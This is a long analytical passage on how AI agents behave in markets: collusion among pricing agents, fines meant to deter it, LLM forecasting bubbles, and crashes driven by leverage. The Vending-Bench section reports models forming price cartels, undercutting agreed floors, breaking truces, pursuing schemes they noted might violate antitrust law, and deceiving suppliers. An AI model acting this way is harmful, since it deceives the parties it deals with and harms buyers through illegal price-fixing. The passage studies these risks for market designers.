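Each shop is tempted to cheat. If one keeps to 30 units while the other sells 45, the price is 62.50 dollars and the cheat earns 1,012.50, a gain of 112.50. If the other shop then returns to 40 units for good, the cheat earns 800 a round from then on, which is 100 less than before. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a shop gives to next round's profit compared with this round's. Cheating does not pay if

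$$112.5 \le 100\,(w + w^2 + \dots) = \frac{100\,w}{1-w}, \qquad \text{so } w \ge 0.53.$$

If the other shop takes one round longer to notice, the cheating shop collects its gain twice and the threshold rises to about 0.73. Sellers can sustain collusion more easily when they can watch each other closely, which software does well.

In the example, independent sellers charge 1.5 times cost and a monopolist charges 1.75 times cost. Karten, Crow and Jin report that prices in their stable markets settled between 1.45 and 2.69 times unit cost, which they describe as modestly above cost. In the example, the bottom of that range would be just below the independent sellers' price, and the top would be 107.60 dollars, at which nobody would buy anything.

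That does not prove collusion, because the monopoly ratio, which was 2 in the pricebots' milk market, depends on how much buyers value the good. A fairer yardstick is what the surviving monopolists charged in the same simulation, 3.42 and 3.69 times cost. Sellers' margins over cost in stable markets ranged from a sixth of those monopolists' margins, which looks harmless, to 70%, which is hard to call modest.

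### Agents that reach high prices unprompted

Sellers can learn to keep prices high without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to retaliate when one program cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

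The retaliation matters because high prices can have causes other than collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) cite work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some apparently collusive results occur because programs explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the concern about collusion to finance, where trading agents trained by reinforcement learning sustained collusive profits on their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that innocuous-looking changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went.

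Karten, Crow and Jin present their price wars as the opposite problem to collusion, but one of their three models doesn't fit that description. When buyers compared three sellers and there were no stabilizing firms, none of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices held almost steady at 1.94 times cost. This could be tacit collusion or cautious pricing. Forcing one firm to cut its price and watching how the others respond would help distinguish the two.

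Models collude more openly in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, which evaluates models by having them run businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Vending-Bench Arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the newer model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

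The next round set Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

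Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs. It tried to divide the market by product type, and offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it. It broke 11 truces, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

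GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor of 1.43 times cost, slightly below the lowest price-to-cost ratio in the stabilised markets. A ratio close to 1 therefore does not rule out a cartel, because the sellers may have agreed on a small markup.

By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026), the newest result, reports that these three models did not collude in four Arena games, although all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $14,428 when it ran a machine alone. The other two also earned less in competition than alone, as expected when rivals share customers.

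Four games are too few to show that this is a trend. A group of models that formed a cartel in a quarter of its games would still go four games without one about 32% of the time. The opponents also changed from round to round, so a model's record partly depends on which models were there to accept its offers. In the July round, the models knew they were in a simulation, and the management they could complain to never intervened.

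### Why some agents undercut and others collude

The learning method matters because a program that considers only today's profit has $w = 0$ in the inequality above, so no threat of retaliation can stop it from undercutting. The short-sighted pricebots were therefore caught in endless price wars, while two Q-learners kept prices near the monopoly level. But looking ahead is not enough to produce collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite results in which other learning methods converge to the independent outcome in markets like the one in the example.

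With LLM agents, nobody sets $w$ directly, because it depends on both the model and the prompt. The same market with the same prompt produced bankruptcies with Gemini 3 Flash and steady prices with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An owner who asks an agent for "long-run profit" is asking it to be patient, and collusion requires patience.

What agents can observe may explain much of the difference between the experiments. In the price-war simulation, a firm saw the previous day's prices of a random sample of rivals and its own records from the last three days, and it could not send messages. Such a seller can barely tell which rival cut prices first, let alone threaten to punish it. Arena competitors could propose a deal. The experiments used different markets and different models, so comparing them is not a test, but the comparison suggests that a marketplace can make collusion harder by limiting what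 sellers learn about each other, just as it can soften price wars by limiting what buyers compare.

### Fining firms that divide a market

If agents can learn to collude, a designer might forbid it in the prompt or penalise it from outside. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these approaches in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price, as in the two-shop example. The market had two products with the same demand curve. Each firm could make up to 100 units a round, at 40 dollars a unit for one product and 50 for the other, and the firms differed in which product was cheaper to make.

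Firms acting independently in this market would each sell about 47 units of the product they make more cheaply and 27 of the other, at about 63 dollars, and earn 1,444 a round. If each firm sold only the product it makes more cheaply and left the other to its rival, each could charge the monopoly price of 70 and earn 1,800. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLM firms divide the market this way without exchanging messages. In the new experiment, firms saw prices, quantities and market shares from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes for themselves.

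One group of firms received no rules. A second had a fixed notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. The third faced a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to the next. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks the public record each round against four warning signs:

- firms changing quantities together in the same direction
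- the difference between firms' quantities staying unusually small
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product

A firm that crosses the thresholds moves from good standing to a warning. If the signs of collusion persist, it pays fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Finally, it is suspended and produces nothing for, say, five rounds. Two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. Every round, both firms see their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover.

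Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which this should deter a firm that cares only about profit. If $p$ is the chance of a penalty, $S$ its expected cost and $\Delta\pi$ the gain from colluding, then

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

With the profits above, $\Delta\pi$ is about 356 dollars a round. The lowest fine takes 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800 dollars, so it deters collusion only if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. At the highest rate, the fine deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it in 20% of those rounds.

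The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They did 90 runs under each set of rules and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the levels for independent firms.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
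| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average profit of both firms over a run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect on average, but its effect varied by model. Grok-4 Fast's grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when it played against itself, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph lowered the average grade in all six pairings, but firms did not always comply. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines a run, and suspended firms 12 times.

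This is good evidence that penalties change what LLM firms do when a ban alone doesn't. But it is unclear whether the fines themselves caused the change, because the third group also read a reminder every round to diversify across products, which is more specific than the ban and harder to overlook. Giving firms the reminders without the fines would separate the two effects.

The grades also measure the same things that the monitor punishes, which are a poor guide to what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues noted that their firms often overproduced, settling at roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms do this with opposite products, each product sells for $57.50, about $6 less than if they had competed independently, but the experiment's scale still counts this as severe collusion.

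The profits don't settle the matter either. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for firms without rules, but dividing the profit of a whole run by the equilibrium profit of a single round and subtracting one gives exactly that figure. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, these firms earned less than independent firms would have. So although the fines made firms divide the market less, they may not have lowered the prices buyers paid.

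### A floor at full cost and a cheaper rival

Defenders of price floors can reply that covering one's costs differs from charging a monopoly price, and that without a floor, the firm that survives becomes a monopolist and charges even more. Karten, Crow and Jin similarly describe the stabilizing firm as preventing both sales below cost and the price gouging that follows a collapse.

The reply holds for the floor itself, which is only 1.33 dollars for a firm with an equal share of the orders. But the stabilised firms charged 1.45 to 2.69 dollars, so something else was keeping prices up, most likely the instruction not to follow rivals' price cuts. That instruction forbids even cuts that would not cause any firm a loss. A floor without it would let firms compete on price above cost, but nobody seems to have tested this.

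The higher price gives firms more protection against a loss of customers. Under the simulation's 5% daily tax on cash, a firm selling six units a day at 1.45 dollars ends up with about 14 dollars in reserve, which lasts less than six days if its customers disappear. At 2.69 dollars, the reserve is about 163 dollars and lasts a month. Buyers pay for this extra safety on every purchase, so there is a tradeoff here between solvency and competition.

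The comparison with the surviving monopolist also leaves out the low prices that buyers pay during the price war. Suppose firms sell at cost until all but one have failed, and the survivor then charges 3.42 dollars. Over a year, buyers pay less in total than at a steady 2 dollars unless the monopoly lasts more than about 150 days. How long it lasts depends mostly on whether new sellers can enter.

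A price floor at full cost can keep out newcomers with lower costs. Suppose a newcomer pays 80 cents for a carton of milk, while established shops pay a dollar, and all have an overhead of 2 dollars a day. If the newcomer has only one customer a day, its full cost is 2.80 dollars a carton. The rule forbids it to charge less, while established shops may charge 1.33, so it can't lower its price to attract the customers who would bring its full cost down. If the rule instead spreads the overhead over the six sales the newcomer hopes to make, its floor is 1.13 and it can undercut everyone. Some of the established shops will then fail, but these bankruptcies are the useful kind. A single floor of 1.33 for all sellers would save those shops by preventing the newcomer from passing on its savings.

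All this assumes that somebody knows each seller's costs. In the simulation, every firm had the same unit cost, which was given in its prompt. Real sellers have different costs and a reason to exaggerate them, because a higher reported cost justifies a higher price. A marketplace could check invoices, but dividing overhead between products requires judgement.

Monitoring market shares makes it unnecessary to inspect costs every round, but it can penalize efficient firms. If one firm's cost for its cheap product in the Cournot market fell from 40 dollars to 25, it would win 80% of the sales by honest competition and the price would fall to about 58 dollars. The product's concentration would then exceed the governance graph's threshold, so a fined firm could not qualify for relief.

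### How competition law treats a shared instruction

US and EU law both prohibit competitors from agreeing to fix prices, including minimum prices. Owners who agree to install the same price floor in their agents are making such an agreement, even if software sets the prices. In the United States, they cannot defend it as a way to prevent bankruptcies, because the Supreme Court rejected "ruinous competition" as a justification for price-fixing in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

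An owner who decides alone never to sell below cost is in a different position, because there is no agreement. US law generally permits firms to arrive at similar prices just by watching each other. Cases in between are harder, such as when five rivals buy the same pricing agent from one vendor and each knows that the others have it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe legal scholars' concern that autonomous agents blur this line between parallel behaviour and agreement. A prosecutor could easily use GPT-5.6 Sol's written offer of a $2.15 floor as evidence, but would find no messages between two Q-learners that had learned to retaliate.

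A legislature can avoid the problem by setting a minimum price itself, as some governments do for alcohol. The floor is then a market control, and a public body rather than the sellers sets its level.

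## Trend-following, herding and bubbles among trading agents

A household buys less milk when the price goes up, which limits how much a shop can charge. But a rise in a share's price can attract buyers, because they expect it to keep rising and can resell the share later. Their orders push the price up further, which attracts more buyers. Economists call this loop positive feedback. It also works in reverse when a falling price makes holders sell, especially if they have borrowed and are forced to.

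A bubble is a rise in an asset's price far above its fundamental value, the price that its expected future payments justify, and it often ends in a crash. A ban on selling at a loss does little against bubbles. While the price rises, everyone who sells makes a profit, and once it falls, the ban stops holders from getting out. Fundamental value is a more useful reference point than the purchase price.

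### A market in which forecasts set the price

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, built a laboratory market that isolates this loop. Six people each advised a pension fund, which could put its money in a bank at 5% interest per period or buy a stock with an average dividend of 3 guilders. The advisers only forecast prices. A program turned their forecasts into demand for the stock and found the price at which demand equalled the fixed supply:

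$$p_t = \frac{1}{1.05}\left(\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1} + 3\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the price in the current period and $\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average of the six forecasts for the next one.

If all six advisers forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60 and the forecast comes true. A price of 60 is the fundamental value because a dividend of 3 then matches the bank's 5% interest. The advisers knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated it.

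But other forecasts also come nearly true. If all six advisers keep forecasting 100, the price is 98.10. The experimenters paid 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing for an error of 7 or more, so each adviser would earn about 1,204 points a period even though their shared forecast is 40 guilders too high. An adviser who alone forecast 60 would miss by more than 30 and earn nothing.

In five of the six markets, the price stayed above five times the fundamental value for at least three periods. Peak prices averaged about 790 guilders across all six markets, not far below the experimenters' limit of 1,000 on forecasts. Nothing outside the market set off these bubbles, and Hommes and colleagues attribute them to trend-chasing.

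### How much trend-following the market can absorb

A short calculation, separate from the published analyses, shows when trend-following becomes dangerous. Suppose a share $s$ of the forecasters follow the trend and the rest always forecast 60. When they forecast the price for period $t+1$, the latest price they know is $p_{t-1}$. The trend-followers start from that price and add $g$ times its last change:

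$$p_{t-1} + g\,(p_{t-1} - p_{t-2}).$$

Let $x_t = p_t - 60$ be the distance from the fundamental value. Putting both kinds of forecast into the price equation gives

$$x_t = \frac{s}{1.05}\left[(1+g)\,x_{t-1} - g\,x_{t-2}\right].$$

A solution of the form $x_t = \lambda^t$ must satisfy

$$\lambda^2 - \frac{s(1+g)}{1.05}\,\lambda + \frac{sg}{1.05} = 0.$$

Deviations die out if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is $sg/1.05$. If the roots are complex, they have the same size, so both are below 1 exactly when the product is. If they are real, both are positive, and the left-hand side at $\lambda = 1$ equals $1 - s/1.05$, which is always above zero, so they lie on the same side of 1. In either case the market is stable if and only if

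$$s\,g < 1.05.$$

The table applies this to six forecasters whose trend-followers have $g = 1.3$.

| Trend-followers among six | $s\,g$ | Swings around 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | halve about every 7 periods |
| 5 | 1.08 | double about every 44 periods |
| 6 | 1.30 | double about every 6 or 7 periods |

Four trend-followers are harmless. With five, the swings grow, but so slowly that a 50-period test might miss the problem.

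This suggests requiring every agent to keep $g$ below 1.05, which makes the market stable whatever the mix of agents, because $s$ cannot exceed 1. An owner can follow this rule without knowing how many other agents follow trends. But the rule is strict. The forecast looks two periods past the last known price, so an agent that continues the latest change in a straight line has $g = 2$. A cap at 1 would halve the change it projects.

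When trend-followers differ in strength, the market's stability depends on the sum of their $g$ divided by the number of all forecasters. If five agents obey a cap of 1, a sixth with $g$ above 1.3 is enough to make the market unstable. With a cap of 0.8, the market could stay stable with one straight-line extrapolator among six. A designer who expects some agents to ignore the rule should therefore set the cap well below the theoretical limit.

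The rule is also hard to enforce, because an exchange can see orders but not the forecasts behind them. The payment scheme discourages agents from following the rule, since an agent that holds back in an already rising market makes worse forecasts than the others and earns less.

### Fifteen language models in the same market

The calculation assumes that each forecaster sticks to one formula. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to 15 language models, with almost the same instructions given to people. Each market had six agents and lasted 50 periods. The paper counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

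The first experiments used uniform markets, in which all six agents ran on the same model. The table shows the results for humans and for some of the models. Overpricing is how far the price was above 60, on average over the whole run, as a percentage of 60.

| Forecasters | Runs | Share with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods for the price to fall to half its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 617% | 13.7 |
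| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 608% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 325% | 8.6 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 240% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 212% | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 142% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 26% | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 1% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 0% | – |

Five models formed bubbles. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts.

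The conclusions hardly change if the bubble threshold is set anywhere from three to seven times the fundamental value, because prices that rise that far usually climb nearly to the cap. But a market classified as having "no bubble" can still be well overpriced. Markets of GPT-4o Mini agents peaked on average at 58% above the fundamental value, which most investors would call a bubble.

In theory, a bubble can be rational. If everyone expects the price's excess over 60 to grow by 5% each period, it will, and nobody makes a forecasting error. The researchers therefore tested whether prices grew faster than that. Prices did in every o3-mini bubble and 95% of Qwen3-14B bubbles, but only 17% of o3 bubbles.

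These results are compatible with earlier work suggesting that LLM traders would calm markets, though they seem to contradict it. Saxena and colleagues cite studies from 2025 by Henning and colleagues and by Muntoni, which found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and one by Wang and colleagues, in which newer reasoning models valued assets at their fundamentals. The new experiment reproduces the first finding with weaker models and the second with frontier models. The bubbles come mostly from models in between, which can fit a curve to past prices and rely on it but don't work out what the stock is worth.

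To measure that willingness, the researchers showed every model the same six prices, rising from 53.65 to 67.47, and asked it to forecast the price two periods ahead. Continuing the last rise in a straight line gives 75.43, while an agent with a cap of 1 on $g$ would answer 71.45. The models whose markets formed bubbles were those that gave high forecasts and scored in the middle on mathematics and science tests.

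Two further tests each changed one thing. In the first, the researchers varied whether Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it. In the second, they left reasoning off but asked the agents to look for curved and accelerating trends, and bubbles formed in 52% of 40 markets. So an owner can help cause a bubble just by asking an agent to analyse price trends carefully.

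Prompts can apparently work in the other direction too. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had LLM agents trade in a simulated auction, where the agents' beliefs followed recent price changes. Prompts that strengthened or weakened particular reasoning habits significantly changed the size of the bubbles. An instruction against extrapolation is therefore worth trying, but the study does not show that agents would keep following it once ignoring it became more profitable.

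### When the other agents follow the trend

Saxena and colleagues ran one market in which each of the six agents used a different model. In single-model markets, two of these models (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) always formed bubbles, two (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash) kept prices at or near 60, and two (Gemma and R1-Llama) were biased but formed no bubbles.

The researchers ran this market 50 times, changing only the random draws. Bubbles formed in 52% of the runs, while in 30% the price hardly moved. In 12%, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and a bubble came later. A tester who ran the market three times, as Karten, Crow and Jin did with each setting of their price war, would have had an 11% chance of seeing no bubble.

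Two trend-followers among six should not be able to do this alone. If the other four always forecast 60, the condition above requires a $g$ of more than 3.15. If just GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept to 60, the cap on forecasts would have held the price below about 660. Some prices went well above that, so the frontier models must have joined in.

To observe this, the researchers placed one frontier model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash each began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend after those forecasts earned little.

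| Sixth agent beside five Qwen3-14B | Its points per period | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for the price to fall to half its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini blended the two methods for a while, then stopped using the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the other agents' forecasts and based its own on them. It earned more than the Qwen agents around it, which averaged 388 points, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise, but bubbles still formed in every run and took slightly longer to deflate than they did with six Qwen agents. These results only partly support Saxena and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 Mini dampened the market's swings.

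This is the study's most important result for anyone designing rules. The calculation held $s$ fixed, but in a real population it rises whenever trend-following is more profitable. A market with four trend-followers can therefore be stable until a fifth agent notices what they are earning and joins them. The owner of a cautious agent is tempted to switch strategies, just like the owner of a pricebot among undercutters. A model that prices the stock perfectly among copies of itself may not do so among trend-followers.

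When shown the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash all identified the 2008 experiment. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which nobody had given it. None of the models could report how high the bubbles went, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge does not drive their main results. That is convincing for the bubbles, since Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think showed no sign of recognising the experiment. The conclusion is less convincing for the stable markets, because a model that recognises a well-known exercise with a definite answer may stick to that answer more firmly than it would when trading a real company's shares, whose future dividends nobody knows.

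The study also covers only one market with six different models, and its agents don't trade or borrow, so they can't go bankrupt. The even split between bubbles and calm is specific to that mixture, and a bubble always formed with five Qwen agents.

### Shared models and the case for diversity

If agents that make similar decisions drive prices away from fundamental value together, a natural remedy is to make the agents more varied. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes the concern that wide adoption of similar trading strategies may make markets fragile. Language models add to this concern because thousands of owners can build agents on the same base model, and those agents can inherit the same mistakes.

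Forecasting errors move the price more when traders share them, because independent errors partly cancel. In the price equation, if one forecaster in six overestimates the next price by 15 guilders, the current price rises by 2.38 guilders. If all six do, it rises by 14.29. This difference matters even more in a large population.

Giving each copy of a model a different prompt or random seed may not be enough to prevent bubbles. In all but one of the markets where every agent ran on the same model, the copies made different forecasts, but for every model except Qwen3-32B, either all the runs had bubbles or none did. Using a single model can also be harmless, as it was with Gemini-3-Flash. A single-model market is as safe as its model, so it is easier to test, but the consequences are much worse if the test misses a flaw.

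An older argument for diversity comes from research by Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart on what they called computational ecologies. Between 1988 and 1991, they studied programs that choose among shared resources, such as computers on a network. Each resource becomes less useful as more programs use it, and each program acts on outdated information.

Suppose 100 shops choose daily between wholesalers A and B. Each wants the shorter queue but knows only yesterday's numbers. If 60 went to A yesterday, all 100 go to B today and all 100 go to A tomorrow. Each shop responds sensibly to what it knows, but together they create the longest possible queue every day.

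Now give each shop its own taste for A, worth somewhere between $-h$ and $h$ places in the queue, with tastes spread evenly across that range. A shop picks A if its taste outweighs A's extra customers from yesterday. If $n$ shops went to A yesterday, the number today is

$$n' = 50 - \frac{100}{h}\,(n - 50),$$

as long as the result lies between 0 and 100. With $h = 200$, the imbalance halves every day, from 60 shops at A to 45 and then to 52 or 53. With $h = 50$ it doubles every day until all the shops move together again. Diversity works in this example, but only if $h$ is above 100. A little variety changes nothing in the end.

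*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) describes a procedure that produces the variety automatically. It increases the number of agents that use effective strategies and reduces the number that use other strategies. Starting from a nearly uniform population, the procedure created a diverse one and turned chaotic behaviour into a stable state.

Stability of this kind can reduce performance. If A is so much better that shops should tolerate 20 more customers there, the queues balance when 60 shops choose A. With tastes spread up to 200, only about 53 do. In 1998, Thomas and Sycara proved a general version of this in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*. With infinitely many agents, artificial differences in preference shift the resting point, so performance suffers. Differences in the cost of switching leave the resting point where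 it was, and in their simulations this gave stability with nearly optimal payoffs under some conditions. A designer who wants variety should therefore prefer to vary how readily agents switch.

These results may not carry over to asset prices. Crowding at a wholesaler is negative feedback because an agent gains by leaving the crowd, whereas in a bubble an agent gains by joining it, at least for a while. Hogg and Huberman's procedure rewards whatever works, and among five Qwen agents, following the trend worked better than forecasting 60. Using the procedure in that market would probably raise $s$ and make things worse. This is an inference from two separate lines of research, and nobody seems to have tested it with LLM agents.

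Ecologists have a more general objection. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) starts from a known result about systems whose parts affect each other at random. Let $S$ be the number of parts, $C$ the share of possible links that exist, $\sigma$ the variation in the strength of the links, and $d$ the average strength with which a part returns to normal by itself. A large system is likely to be stable only if

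$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < d.$$

More variety in how agents affect each other raises $\sigma$ and makes stability less likely. But as the title indicates, variety in how quickly the parts respond can help keep a complex system stable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists both herding among trading agents and chaotic behaviour among different kinds of AI as dangers for an electricity market run by agents.

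A rule to "use different models" is too vague. Limiting the share of trading that runs on any one base model would be a reasonable market control against shared mistakes, but it would not stop a bubble in which different models learn the same strategy from the same rising price. To stop that kind of bubble, some agents have to keep trading on fundamental value while they lose money doing so, and somebody has to cover their losses.

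### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

Agents can also start bubbles on purpose. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1990 that well-informed speculators may buy before trend-followers do, knowing that the price rise will draw them in, and then sell to them at the higher price. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that trading programs can learn to do this together.

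The work, with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, extends their experiments on collusion among Q-learning traders. Those programs only reacted to past results, but the new ones can also plan for how a trade today will change the market they face later. When the asset's value rises, the programs buy together and push the price above what the news justifies. Trend-followers buy as well. The programs then sell, and the price returns to its fundamental value. The programs coordinate without exchanging messages and profit both as the price rises and as it falls.

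Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), which announces a talk by Dou, explains why this is harder to coordinate than an ordinary cartel. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so the plan tends to fail when it is worth most. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator defects early and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of penalising it. The programs nevertheless learned rules under which certain price movements trigger a change in everyone's behaviour, and they settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong.

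Goldstein argues that such experiments tell us more about real markets than experiments with people do, because algorithms can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is true of Q-learning programs but not of LLM agents. Agents running on o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times when explaining their forecasts. Even a Q-learning program can learn only from the market its designers built, and real trend-followers who keep losing money might stop following trends. The result shows that programs can find this strategy without instruction, but how often they would find it in a real market is unknown.

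It does strengthen the case for limiting extrapolation. If ordinary agents respond less to price changes, speculators have fewer trend-followers to sell to and less reason to start a bubble. The limit wouldn't constrain the speculators, because they know the fundamental value and don't extrapolate. A rule could instead forbid an agent to buy above its own estimate of the asset's value, but an exchange can't see that estimate. Goldstein suggests that regulators reconsider their traditional reliance on evidence of communication or intent.

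## Borrowing limits, forced sales and chains of default

Trend-followers sell because they expect the price to keep falling, but a fund that has borrowed may have to sell an asset it thinks is cheap when its lender wants part of the loan back. These forced sales can crash a market even when every fund knows the asset's fundamental value, so limiting how much agents extrapolate from past prices does not prevent such crashes.

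### A margin call in numbers

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own capital, borrows $40 million and buys assets worth $50 million. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 5, which is the most its lender allows. If the price falls by 5%, the assets are worth $47.5 million. The debt is still $40 million, so the fund's capital falls to $7.5 million and its leverage rises above 6. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand that the fund bring its leverage back to 5. With $7.5 million of capital, the fund may hold only $37.5 million of assets, so it must sell $10 million. If those sales push the price down another 5%, it must sell $7.5 million more.

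In general, a fund with capital $W$ at a cap of $\lambda$ must respond to a price fall of $r$ by selling

$$S = \lambda(\lambda - 1)\,r\,W.$$

The factor $\lambda(\lambda-1)$ is 20 at a cap of 5, 2 at a cap of 2, and zero for a fund that has not borrowed.

How far the price falls depends on how many funds are in the same position. The table tracks forced sales until they stop, assuming each $1 million sold lowers the price by 0.5%.

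| Funds at the cap | Total fall in price | Capital left in each fund | Lenders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | $3.8 million | none |
| 2 | 37% | $0.4 million | none |
| 3 | more than 46% | none | part of each loan |

With one or two funds, the lenders get all their money back under the cap, but with three, they also lose money. If no fund had sold after the first 5% fall, each would still have had $7.5 million and every loan would have been fully covered.

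But a lender can't safely wait alone. If the other two lenders call in their loans, the price falls by 37%, and the lender that waits is left with collateral worth $31.5 million for a loan of $40 million. It loses about $8.5 million, when it would have lost less than $2 million by calling in its loan too. So each lender is right to make the margin call, even though the rule is bad for the lenders as a group.

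### Crashes among funds that know the right price

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates this mechanism in a market with one asset, whose fundamental value is 1. Noise traders buy and sell it almost at random, with a slight pull towards that value. Ten funds know the value and buy only when the price is below it. At a price of 0.90, the most cautious fund wants 50 cents' worth of the asset for every dollar of its capital, and the most aggressive wants 5 dollars' worth. A bank lends the funds whatever they need beyond their own capital, up to the cap, and investors move money to funds that have done well recently.

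In quiet periods the aggressive funds earn the most and attract the most money, so average leverage gradually rises. Their buying also keeps the price close to 1, which makes the market look safe. Then the noise traders sell a little, and some funds hit the cap and face margin calls. Thurner and colleagues found that the noise traders' selling before a crash was not unusual. All the largest price falls happened when at least one fund was at its cap.

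A fund below the borrowing cap steadies the market by buying when the price drops, but once it reaches the cap, it sells when the price drops. *Machine Spirits* seemed to call for agents that keep trading on fundamental value. All ten funds here do so, but they still cause crashes because they trade with borrowed money.

Without borrowing, price changes in the simulation stayed close to a normal distribution, in which a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a fall of three. With borrowing, the chance of a fall larger than $R$ shrank only as $R^{-\gamma}$. With a borrowing cap of about 7.5, $\gamma$ was 3, which is typical of American stocks and makes a fall twice as large only eight times rarer. With a cap of 10, $\gamma$ was about 2.5 and extreme falls were more common.

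In a later simulation, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), leverage also produced extreme price moves, but mainly when little pulled the price back towards its fundamental value. Thurner and colleagues had also attributed the clustering of large moves to leverage, but in this simulation clustering barely changed with leverage and depended on how weak that pull was.

Funds in such a market are unlikely to keep limiting their own borrowing voluntarily. When Thurner and colleagues gave nine funds a cap of 3 and the tenth a higher one, the tenth earned its investors more. It would therefore attract more investment, much as a single pricebot that undercut its patient rivals took their customers.

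### A cap that tightens at the wrong moment

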